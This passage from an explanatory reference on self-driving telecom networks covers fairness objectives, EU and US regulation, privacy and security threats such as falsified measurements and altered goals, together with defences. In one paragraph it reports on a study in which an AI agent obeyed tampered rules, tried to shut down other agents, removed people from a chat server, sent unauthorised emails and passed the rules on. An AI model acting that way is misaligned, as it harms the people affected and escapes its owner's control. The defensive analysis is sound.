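Even after that date, the duties probably won't cover most self-driving networks. Under the amended Act, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes AI that optimises a network and adapts it to customers' needs, but includes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Ericsson's system, which trades streaming speed against cell throughput, looks much more like the excluded example.

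The operator's legal status also affects whether a system is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system in this category is high-risk only if a government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one operator but not another.

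Software that protects emergency calls is a harder case. Its purpose could count as reducing risks to people's health and safety, as the amended Act requires. But under the draft guidelines, a safety component should also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which call-handling software might not do. The Commission published the draft in May, before the EU adopted the amendment, so the final version may treat such software differently. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be law, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

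High-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them, according to McCann FitzGerald. If the operator of an exempt system later wanted to let it lower its own targets, the operator would have to decide whether this was a significant design change.

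## Who gains and who loses by the choice of goal?

An operator can approve and record every change to a network's goal and still treat some customers badly. When a network is busy, capacity that one person uses is unavailable to everyone else, so the choice of goal determines who gets less. The mobile cell described earlier, with nine users near the antenna and one far away, is a simple example.

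| Objective | Each near user | Distant user | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 0.5 | 90.5 | 9.5% |
| Max-min fairness | 3.4 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 65.5% |

*Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) uses a measure called the price of fairness, which is the total benefit a network gives up to be fair. In the table, benefit is measured in megabits.

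### Three ways to divide a cell

Maximum throughput delivers the most data from the same equipment. Chen and Hooker give a similar example from disaster relief, where crews who repair the power grid in cities first will reconnect more households quickly. But rural households may face very long blackouts, and the distant user in the cell gets nothing. Throughput also measures megabits, not how much people benefit from them. An extra megabit means little to someone who has 11 and a great deal to someone who has none, so even someone who cares only about total benefit has reason to reject this objective. If benefit grows with the logarithm of speed, maximising total benefit leads to proportional fairness.

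Proportional fairness gives all ten users an equal share of the cell's time. It matches a solution that John Nash derived in 1950 for how rational people would bargain. Each person's starting point is what they would have if the talks failed, and the agreement maximises the product of their gains from there. Chen and Hooker object that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement. If two customers are dividing 10 megabits and would otherwise have nothing, each gets 5. If one of them is guaranteed 6, that customer gets 8 and the other gets 2.

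Chen and Hooker think that judging fairness requires comparing one person's benefit with another's, which Nash's axioms also rule out. In the cell, the formula gives the distant user a tenth of the time however poor their signal is. If the signal gets five times worse, their speed falls from 0.5 megabits to 0.1.

The usual argument for max-min fairness comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people agreeing on the rules of their society before they knew their own place in it. He argued that nobody could rationally accept being the worst off unless they would have been even worse off under any other rules. Someone who might turn out to live in the farmhouse at the edge of coverage would therefore choose max-min fairness. But under max-min fairness, nine people lose about two thirds of the speed they would have under proportional fairness so that one can gain 3 megabits.

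Chen and Hooker want to give priority to people in the greatest need, but "not at unlimited cost". They build on a scheme by Hooker and Williams, in which a manager chooses a threshold in the same units as the benefit. With a threshold of 2 megabits, anyone within 2 megabits of the slowest user gets priority. A threshold of zero maximises the total, and a very large one produces max-min fairness. A manager could explain 2 megabits to customers more easily than an alpha of 1.5. But the original scheme did not penalise reducing other disadvantaged users to the slowest user's level. Chen and Hooker's version helps the worst-off user first, then the next, and so on.

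How much performance a network loses by being fair also depends on the period over which the controller has to be fair. Suppose one person could get 10 megabits per second and another 2, and a minute later their signals swap. A controller that equalises their speeds at every moment gives each of them 1.7. If it only has to equalise their averages over the two minutes, it can give all the cell's capacity to whoever has the better signal, and each averages 5. Si Salem and colleagues argue that fairness over time generally reduces performance less for this reason. They also proved that no controller can guarantee this kind of fairness if conditions may change without restriction, so their method assumes limits on how erratic the changes can be. Averaging over time doesn't help a farmhouse whose signal is always poor, and it can leave someone without service for a minute when they need to call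 an ambulance.

### Saving energy at the edge of coverage

Dropping distant users can improve a cell's energy per bit, as the earlier example showed, but the saving may go mostly to other people. Suppose an antenna in a remote valley uses 1 kilowatt and serves four houses overnight. Switching it off for six hours a night saves about 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $438, or about 4 cents a year for each of the operator's 10,000 customers if the operator passes it on. Everyone also benefits slightly from lower emissions. The four households lose their mobile service every night. Most nights they won't notice, so average customer satisfaction would hardly change, but being unable to call for help on a rare night when they need it could do more harm than years of savings do good.

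The two goals don't always conflict. In the Open RAN simulation described earlier, the arbiter improved both signal strength and energy use, so an operator should look for such improvements before deciding whose service to cut.

Governments also set coverage goals. The EU has non-binding targets to give every household access to a gigabit fixed network by 2030, and every populated area wireless service at least as good as 5G (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If officials count an area as covered because an antenna stands there, a controller could switch that antenna off every night without changing the coverage figures.

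### How investment can widen the gap

Yaqoob and colleagues list "success to the successful" as a systems-thinking trap in which people who start with an advantage collect more of the benefits, which increases their advantage. This can happen in a network if investment goes where returns are highest. Suppose a town has 80 units of capacity and a nearby valley has 20, a gap of 60, and the operator adds 10 units a year.

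| Where new capacity goes | Town after five years | Valley after five years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the town | 130 | 20 | 110 |
| In proportion to existing capacity | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Half to each | 105 | 45 | 60 |
| All to the valley | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Investing in proportion to existing capacity widens the gap by half, though it may seem neutral. Automated planning software could do this without anyone intending it. If the software uses traffic to measure demand, its estimate for the valley will be low, because people with slow connections can't use much data.

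Building costs help explain why companies avoid such places. In June 2026, California's utility regulator approved up to $14.7 million, or about $32,000 a home, to bring fibre to 460 rural homes without adequate service, Broadband Breakfast reports in *California Regulators to Fund Fiber Projects with $32,000 in Per-Location Costs*. One area cost $54,100 a home. If a household paid $50 a month and the network cost nothing to run, the operator would need 53 years to recover $32,000 and 90 years to recover $54,100.

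Public money can change this calculation, but a public programme also has an objective. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a US federal fund of roughly $42 billion for places without fast internet. Before California published its draft plan, the federal agency running the programme told state staff to reduce the cost per location of the most expensive proposals. Another round of negotiation reduced the number of these proposals, according to a document from the state regulator, the CPUC. Under the approved plan, 52.9 per cent of 270,571 locations will get fibre and 27 per cent will get low-orbit satellite service, Fierce Network (2026) reports. A programme that aimed for the best possible connection at each home would presumably have chosen more fibre and either spent more or reached fewer homes.

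These figures show why a gap opens, but not whether automated investment widens it. Testing that would require speed measurements from the same places over several years, including some places where people still made the investment decisions.

### Paying to go first

Paid priority on a single link also helps one sender by delaying others. Suppose ten packets are waiting in a router, and each takes 1 millisecond to send. The last packet leaves after 10 milliseconds. If its sender pays to move it to the front, it leaves after 1 millisecond instead, and each of the other nine leaves 1 millisecond later, so the total delay across the ten packets stays the same.

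Reordering the queue can still be worthwhile, because a millisecond matters more to a video call than to a file download. The argument for paid priority is that senders with urgent traffic will pay more, but a large company can outbid a small one whose traffic is just as urgent. Education Week's *FCC's 'Net Neutrality' Rules Struck Down* (2025) reports that school and educational technology groups fear providers will slow their material and speed up content from businesses that can pay.

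There is better evidence that providers have favored their own services. California's net-neutrality law bans deals that exempt a chosen app from customers' data limits, known as zero-rating. Van Schewick (2026) writes in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that AT&T and Verizon promptly stopped exempting their own video apps when the law became enforceable. Van Schewick is a Stanford law professor who campaigns for such rules.

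Equal treatment can also do harm. In 2018, Verizon slowed the mobile connection that firefighters were using to coordinate crews during what was then California's largest wildfire. According to van Schewick, the company refused to restore full speed unless the firefighters bought a more expensive plan. A rule that treated all traffic alike would not have given them priority either. California's legislature responded in 2019 with a separate law against slowing first responders' connections in an emergency.

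### What the law lets a traffic manager optimise

The United States has no federal net-neutrality rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed them in 2017 and voted to restore them in 2024, but the new order never took effect. In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to issue it. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. New federal rules would therefore need clear authority from Congress, which Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025) describes as unlikely any time soon.

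Federal net-neutrality rules don't stop an American operator from setting its software to favor companies that pay, but state laws may. Fortune (2024) reported that Colorado, Maine, Oregon, Vermont and Washington have strong rules. Perkins Coie expects these laws to influence how providers behave in other states, because many operate nationwide.

California's law is now in doubt because of a condition on the state's $1.42 billion BEAD award. Condition 50 would bar California from enforcing its net-neutrality, affordability and public-safety rules against any provider that receives a share of the money, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon. Van Schewick reads the condition as lasting 14 years and covering everything those providers sell in the state, including mobile service.

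California accepted the federal broadband money on 3 November 2026 but disputed its conditions, according to Johnson's *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (2026). The state told the federal government in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override its laws. The federal agency maintains that the terms still apply, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Until the two sides or a court settles this, an operator in California can't be sure which objectives the state can stop it from using.

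*Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) requires internet providers in the EU to treat traffic equally, but allows them to manage it in ways that are transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate. They may distinguish between categories of traffic whose technical needs are objectively different, but not for commercial reasons. An automated traffic manager could therefore put all video calls ahead of all file downloads, because calls need low delay. It couldn't put one company's calls ahead of another's in return for payment, and an instruction to maximise the operator's revenue from traffic would presumably break the rules too.

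The regulation restricts the reasons for treating traffic differently, but it doesn't specify whether to use proportional or max-min fairness. Even the restriction is harder to enforce when software learns by trial and error. If a controller's objective is to reduce complaints, and users of one video app complain more than others, the controller might learn to favor that app even though nobody programmed it to do so for commercial reasons. Reading the operator's instructions wouldn't reveal the problem, so a regulator would have to compare how similar apps perform.

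In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the regulation with a Digital Networks Act. The European Parliament's official summary describes the proposal as fully keeping net-neutrality principles. *Net Neutrality in the DNA* (2026), by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, finds that the proposal keeps most of the regulation's provisions but not its recitals, the introductory passages that courts and regulators use to interpret the provisions. One recital states that the objective of reasonable traffic management is to use the network efficiently and improve overall transmission quality. In its *DNA Quick Analysis* (2026), the digital-rights group epicenter.works objects that the proposal removes 18 of the 19 recitals.

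The proposal would also let the Commission set the conditions for specialised services, which operators sell with guaranteed quality alongside ordinary internet access. epicenter.works wants independent regulators to decide where ordinary access ends, because a broad definition of specialised services could let operators sell paid fast lanes under that label. Mobile operators are lobbying for fewer net-neutrality rules, while consumer and media groups want the existing rules kept as they are, according to Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*.

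Another dispute is over who pays for the network. A draft report in the European Parliament would create a special category for companies that account for at least 2 per cent of peak internet traffic to EU users. Loi (2026) objects in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* that this would force such companies to pay telecoms operators. The article comes from a technology-industry lobby whose members might have to pay. In late October the draft had not reached the committee's amendment stage, so the 2015 regulation still applies.

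### What a fairer goal needs to know

The choice of objective also determines how closely the network monitors its users, because the software in Feamster and Rexford's design measures whatever its objective requires. To relieve congestion on a link, the software needs to measure only the link's total load. For max-min fairness it must measure each user's speed, and to give priority to video calls it must have some way to recognise them. Giving priority to people in need could require knowing who is ill or what a call is about.

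Customers can't easily check what an operator does with this data. Yaqoob and colleagues mention operators that profile customers and sell the results to advertisers. People respond by trying to block the tracking, and the paper compares this to an arms race. The EU regulation forbids operators from monitoring specific content to manage traffic, but a record of when and where a phone was active can reveal a lot without any content.

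As a precaution, operators often publish or store figures only for groups. If an operator deletes any figure based on fewer than ten customers, nobody can use it to tell when a particular family was at home. But this also removes the valley with four houses from the data, along with the evidence that its service is poor. The operator could combine it with other remote valleys, or let phones count their own failures and report only a monthly total. Either would protect the households better than a full record of their activity, but would make the fault harder to locate.

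### Who has the right to choose?

Operators have a claim to set the goal because they pay for the network and understand it best. Their claim is stronger where unhappy customers can switch to a rival. But people in remote places, who may be the most likely to lose from an operator's objective, often have the fewest alternatives.

Customers know which of their own applications matter most. An operator could let each household rank its video calls above its downloads, which would affect only that household's share of capacity. But if customers could rank their traffic above other people's, nearly everyone would have a reason to mark everything urgent.

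A regulator can consider people who aren't an operator's customers and can demand data that the public never sees. But it has only the powers the law gives it, as the FCC discovered, and companies lobby it. Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, but they act slowly, and a majority living in towns could vote for faster speeds there even if this made service in the valley worse.

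In California, the legislature passed the net-neutrality law, and the utility regulator administers the broadband grant. According to van Schewick, it was up to the governor whether to accept the grant, and a federal agency wrote the condition that could suspend enforcement of the law. If a new legislature passed stricter rules next year, the state could be unable to enforce them against the largest providers for more than a decade.

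Yaqoob and colleagues compare some of the ethical decisions that operators make for their users to the trolley problem, in which helping many people means harming a few. It seems reasonable for legislatures and regulators to set limits that protect everyone, such as a minimum service and a ban on commercial discrimination, and for operators to choose an objective within those limits. The minimum service matters most to people who might lose out under both the market and a majority vote.

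### Contesting a decision nobody can see

Feamster and Rexford suggested a spam filter that learns from features such as the number identifying the network a message came from. Yaqoob and colleagues use this example to warn that a filter can block legitimate messages (false positives) and that software can reinforce existing stereotypes.

Suppose a mail system receives a million messages, half of them legitimate. One small network sends 10,000 of them, of which 9,000 are spam and 1,000 are legitimate. If the filter can't tell these messages apart, blocking the whole network causes 1,000 errors and letting everything through causes 9,000. A filter that minimises errors will block the network. This stops only 0.2 per cent of all legitimate messages, which looks excellent in a report, but the network's honest customers can't reach anyone on the system.

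The choice would reverse if the operator counted each blocked legitimate message as more than nine times as bad as a spam message that gets through. Someone has to choose that weighting, and the people it affects most are probably not the operator's customers and may not know about it. A sender whose message disappears might assume the recipient is ignoring them, and the recipient doesn't know it was sent.

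When the filter blocks a message, the sender needs notice of the block, a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "your network sends mostly spam", and access to a person who can correct the decision. If an appeal succeeds, the operator should check everyone else on that network instead of waiting for each of them to complain. The operator could also find such cases without appeals by reporting false positives for each network, not just overall. It is harder to decide how much to explain to each sender, because spammers can read the same explanation and move to another network.

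## How does the choice of goal affect security?

Security is a difficult goal for a self-driving network because attackers, unlike bad weather or heavy evening traffic, adapt to defences. Spammers who read a filter's explanation, for example, can move to another network. Security is also hard to measure. An operator can measure download speeds every few minutes and see whether a change improved them, but no instrument measures security in the same way. A controller that optimises only what it can measure may therefore weaken security to improve its measured results. Attackers can also target the goal itself. Anyone who can alter it, or falsify the measurements that the controller compares with it, can make a well-designed network act against its owner's interests.

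### Why security is hard to measure

Serious attacks are rare, and a quiet year looks the same whether the defences worked or nobody attacked. Suppose an operator installs software to inspect traffic. If the software works, the chance of a serious breach is 1 per cent a year, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. An engineer who starts with even odds that it works should raise them after a quiet year to only

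0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = 52 per cent

Even ten quiet years would raise them only to 72 per cent. The inspection adds delay and uses electricity, and both appear in the measurements every day.

An operator may also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. *C-RE-ACT* (2026) considers an attacker who slows an Open RAN network while imitating such a fault, so that the operator sends the problem to its maintenance team instead of its security team. The O-RAN Alliance's catalogue of 56 risks classifies 34 as degraded performance or denial of service, and faulty equipment can cause similar symptoms. If the imitation succeeds, the operator's count of security incidents does not include the attack.

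Counting blocked attacks is also a poor measure of security. The count goes up when attackers try harder, and also when a filter blocks harmless traffic, so it is susceptible to Campbell's law. GSMA Intelligence's *Cybersecurity threats will raise the bar for future AI-Native Networks* reports that many operators have instead judged security by whether staff follow the required procedures, and that pressure to go beyond this is growing. Attackers can study procedures too. Yaqoob and colleagues' list of systems-thinking traps includes "escalation", in which an adversary responds to more pressure by pushing back harder.

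### What an efficient network removes

Suppose two links connect a town to the rest of a network. Each costs $1,000 a month and carries 4 units of traffic but has room for 10. A controller whose goal is to carry all the traffic at the lowest cost will put all 8 units on one link and cancel the other. This saves $12,000 a year, and customers may not notice any difference until someone cuts the remaining link and disconnects the whole town.

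The operator could add the expected cost of an outage to the objective. If an outage would cost $300,000 and has an estimated 2 per cent chance of happening each year, based on past records, the expected annual loss is $6,000, so the controller still gives up the second link. That may be sensible if the only risk is accidents, but an attacker who wants to disconnect the town now needs to cut only one link, which makes that link a better target. If the chance of an outage rises to 5 per cent, the expected loss is $15,000 and giving up the second link no longer saves money. The controller can't estimate this increase from records made while the town had two links.

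People also trade security for performance. Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication*, consulted a large 5G equipment manufacturer, which said that traditional 5G networks typically leave optional security controls off because of bandwidth and possible bottlenecks. A controller that could reduce delay by switching off encryption would presumably do the same. The manufacturer also said that operators almost always use these controls when they spread base-station software across distant sites, where they can't physically protect the links. This is one company's account, but it suggests that operators accept some loss of performance for security when the exposure is obvious.

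### A weight or a constraint?

An operator can include security in a goal by giving it a weight, so that the controller trades it against performance, or by making it a constraint. The instruction in RFC 9315 to keep a customer's traffic away from one vendor's equipment, even at the expense of service, is a constraint. To express it as a weight, the operator could tell the controller to minimise

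delay + 20 milliseconds if the route crosses the vendor's equipment

The two versions agree on a quiet night but not when the network is under strain.

| Situation | Delay through the vendor's equipment | Delay on the other route | Choice with the weight | Choice with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 10 ms | 25 ms | Other route | Other route |
| Busy evening | 10 ms | 40 ms | Vendor's equipment | Other route |
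| Other route fails | 10 ms | None | Vendor's equipment | No service |

If the operator uses the weight, anyone who can slow down the other route can push the customer's traffic onto the equipment it was supposed to avoid. A larger penalty makes this harder, but when the other route fails completely, no finite penalty will keep the traffic off that equipment unless the operator also penalizes having no service. The constraint prevents this, but it adds 15 milliseconds of delay on a quiet night and 30 on a busy evening, and the customer loses service entirely when the other route fails. The RFC's example allows "reduced service levels" but doesn't specify whether that includes no service at all, so the operator has to decide in advance.

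A constraint protects only what it specifies, so an operator can't just write "be secure" but can require encryption on a link, or enough capacity to survive the loss of any one link. The capacity requirement would have kept both links to the town. Clemm and colleagues list levels of encryption, availability and isolation among the things an intent can specify. A weight seems better suited to choices of degree, such as what share of low-risk traffic to inspect. A constraint is safer if a single failure could permanently expose a customer's data, because extra speed the rest of the year can't undo the exposure.

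### How false measurements change the goal

A false measurement can have exactly the same effect as a different goal. The antenna controller from the start of this reference changes its power by gain × (target speed − measured speed). If reports overstate the true speed by an error *e*, the change becomes

gain × (target − (true speed + *e*)) = gain × ((target − *e*) − true speed)

If the target is 20 megabits per second and the measurements read 5 too high, the power settles at a level that gives customers 15. The controller's figures show 20, and the target on file is unchanged. Adjusting the gain does not affect this result, for the same reason as before.

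*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) tested a dishonest cell in an Open RAN network that several companies share. A company in such a network may earn more if its cells serve more phones, so it has a motive to exaggerate its cells' performance. The researchers connected a simulation of six cells and 50 moving phones to real controller software. The software's goal is to give every phone the best service, so it predicts the quality a phone would get from each nearby cell and moves phones accordingly. When one cell falsified its performance reports, its average number of phones rose from 4.27 to 10.61 and one neighbour's fell from 14.34 to 8.21, although the software's goal had not changed.

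The harm a false report can do depends on the network's goal. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) rates the severity for six uses of network measurements. The rating is low for analysing the quality that users of particular applications experience, but high for traffic steering and energy saving. An energy saver that receives false reports might switch off a group of cells and disconnect the people using them. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Adding energy saving to a network's goals allows the software to switch cells off, so a false report can then cause an outage.

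Software can look for reports that don't fit the usual pattern. Aizikovich and colleagues' detector caught every false report in its test, with an accuracy of 99.2 per cent. Judging by its published scores, about 18 per cent of the test reports were false, and it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the genuine ones. If one report in 10,000 were false, the same detector would raise roughly 100 false alarms for each false report it caught. Assessing several reports together eliminated false alarms in the test, but it makes detection slower. Alimohammadi and colleagues' detection rates ranged from 62 to 99 per cent, and were higher with larger errors and longer series of reports. These researchers changed values at random, and an attacker who chose small changes carefully would probably be harder to catch.

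### What an altered goal does

Someone who alters the goal can cause harm without falsifying any measurements. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone changes a single number, the web response code that counts as success, from 200 (the request worked) to 404 (the page wasn't found). Software that favours whatever succeeds most often would then favour the options that fail most often.

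In a self-driving network, the control loop would also enforce the altered goal. If an engineer notices poor service and resets an antenna by hand, the loop may treat the repair as intent drift and reverse it. The engineer has to find and restore the goal itself, which may take a while because an altered goal, like a mistranslated one, can leave the network stable and apparently successful.

The clearest example of an altered goal comes from outside telecoms. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that followed a rules document after someone other than the agent's owner had changed it. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and passed the altered rules on to other agents.

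### Incidents in networks and operators' concerns

The best-documented failures from false inputs in real networks were accidents. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied every major outage in a large cloud provider's network between 2019 and 2024. Incorrect inputs to the central controller were the most common cause, accounting for more than a third of the outages. In one case, after an update, the software that maps the network stopped waiting for every router to respond, and its map left out about a third of the available capacity. The controller calculated the best possible routes for that map, which led to congestion and throttled traffic. The faulty map passed the existing checks, which only made sure that it wasn't empty and that no region was missing entirely.

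These bugs show how much damage a false input can do even when the objective and the optimiser are sound, but not how often someone would supply one deliberately. The two studies of false radio reports used simulated or emulated networks, and the AI system that accessed an Australian government portal wasn't running a network. GSMA Intelligence mentions a real attack on a telecoms operator that began through an internal email server, but there is no sign that the attacker changed a network's goals. The attack is still a warning, because people with permission to set those goals probably use email too.

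Telecoms operators are deploying AI agents despite their concerns about them. *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports that 57.5 per cent of 260 people surveyed in the industry thought the complexities of AI agents in telecoms networks had not been properly addressed. Operators told GSMA Intelligence that they worry about false alarms, missed threats and decisions nobody can explain. More than half of telecoms companies already run agents in production, according to Google Cloud research in PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. Over 74 per cent of operators plan to use them in several network processes within two years, with closed-loop automation coming later, according to Heavy Reading's *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025).

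*TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify what they do. TM Forum is also developing a certificate for trustworthy AI governance with Accenture (Telecompaper, *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*). The certificate could confirm that an operator has suitable procedures, but it is harder to check whether those procedures would stop an attack.

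### What the defences cost

The O-RAN Alliance requires IPsec, a standard method of encrypting and authenticating data, on the link that carries measurements and commands between base stations and their controller. IPsec adds at least 57 bytes to each packet, according to *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023). That is more than half the size of a 100-byte report but less than 4 per cent of a 1,500-byte packet. On another link inside the radio network, Michaelides and colleagues measured an extra delay of about 0.06 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters to a control loop that takes at least 10 milliseconds. However, they found that protecting the whole path of a user's data can by itself push the round trip past 1 millisecond, the target for 5G's most delay-sensitive services. An operator may therefore have to choose between full protection and the 1-millisecond target.

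Future quantum computers may be able to break the methods that networks now use to agree on encryption keys. *Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN* (Perera, Mackay and colleagues, 2026) found that a quantum-resistant method adds about 3 to 5 milliseconds to link setup, and that the control loops stayed stable in tests.

A dishonest cell can send false reports with valid credentials, so the operator needs to compare its reports with other evidence as well as authenticate them. CrossCheck, a system by Krentsel and colleagues, checks reports across the whole network using the fact that traffic entering a router must also leave it. If 200 units go in and 120 come out on the other links, the last link must be carrying 80. Over four weeks alongside a real network, CrossCheck raised no false alarms and caught the one known error, a bug that doubled the estimates of demand for most of three days before staff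 noticed. Each check takes about 10 seconds, which is acceptable for a controller that acts every few minutes but far too slow for one that acts every 10 milliseconds. CrossCheck is designed to catch bugs, and an attacker who controlled enough routers might be able to make false figures agree.

Clemm and colleagues recommend that only authenticated and authorised people should be able to change an intent, and that the system should detect tampering. They also suggest keeping security goals at a "deeper" level that overrides other goals and that routine operations can't change. Software allowed to lower its own speed targets could not then relax an encryption requirement. They mention insiders who forge intents, which is a reason to require a second person's approval for important changes, although legitimate emergency changes would also have to wait for that approval.

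**Checks before a change.** Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence for AI agents is fairly strong when they only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete when they can change the network. They recommend independent checks that an agent can't bypass, followed by a trial on a small part of the network. AT&T already uses agents to simulate the effects of configuration changes before applying them, PYMNTS reports. If a trial has three 20-minute stages, an urgent repair takes an hour to reach everyone. A check for broken configurations may miss a malicious goal, because a configuration that gives one district slower service can be valid.

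An operator with 100 cells might let its energy saver switch off no more than five every 15 minutes, so that a false report could disconnect only a few places before someone had a chance to react. But if the software normally switches off 40 cells each night, the limit would stretch that to nearly two hours, and cells still waiting to be switched off would use electricity that the operator wanted to save. The limit should apply only to switching cells off, so that they can all come back on at once.

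Clemm and colleagues recommend that a network be able to roll back automatically to an earlier safe state. A rollback undoes legitimate changes made since then, possibly including a security fix. It also needs a trigger. In the example of the antenna with overstated speeds, the controller's figures show that it is meeting its target, so a rollback that relies on those figures would never begin. The operator needs a separate source of speed data, such as tests on customers' phones, and a copy of the original goals that can't be accessed from the account used to change them.
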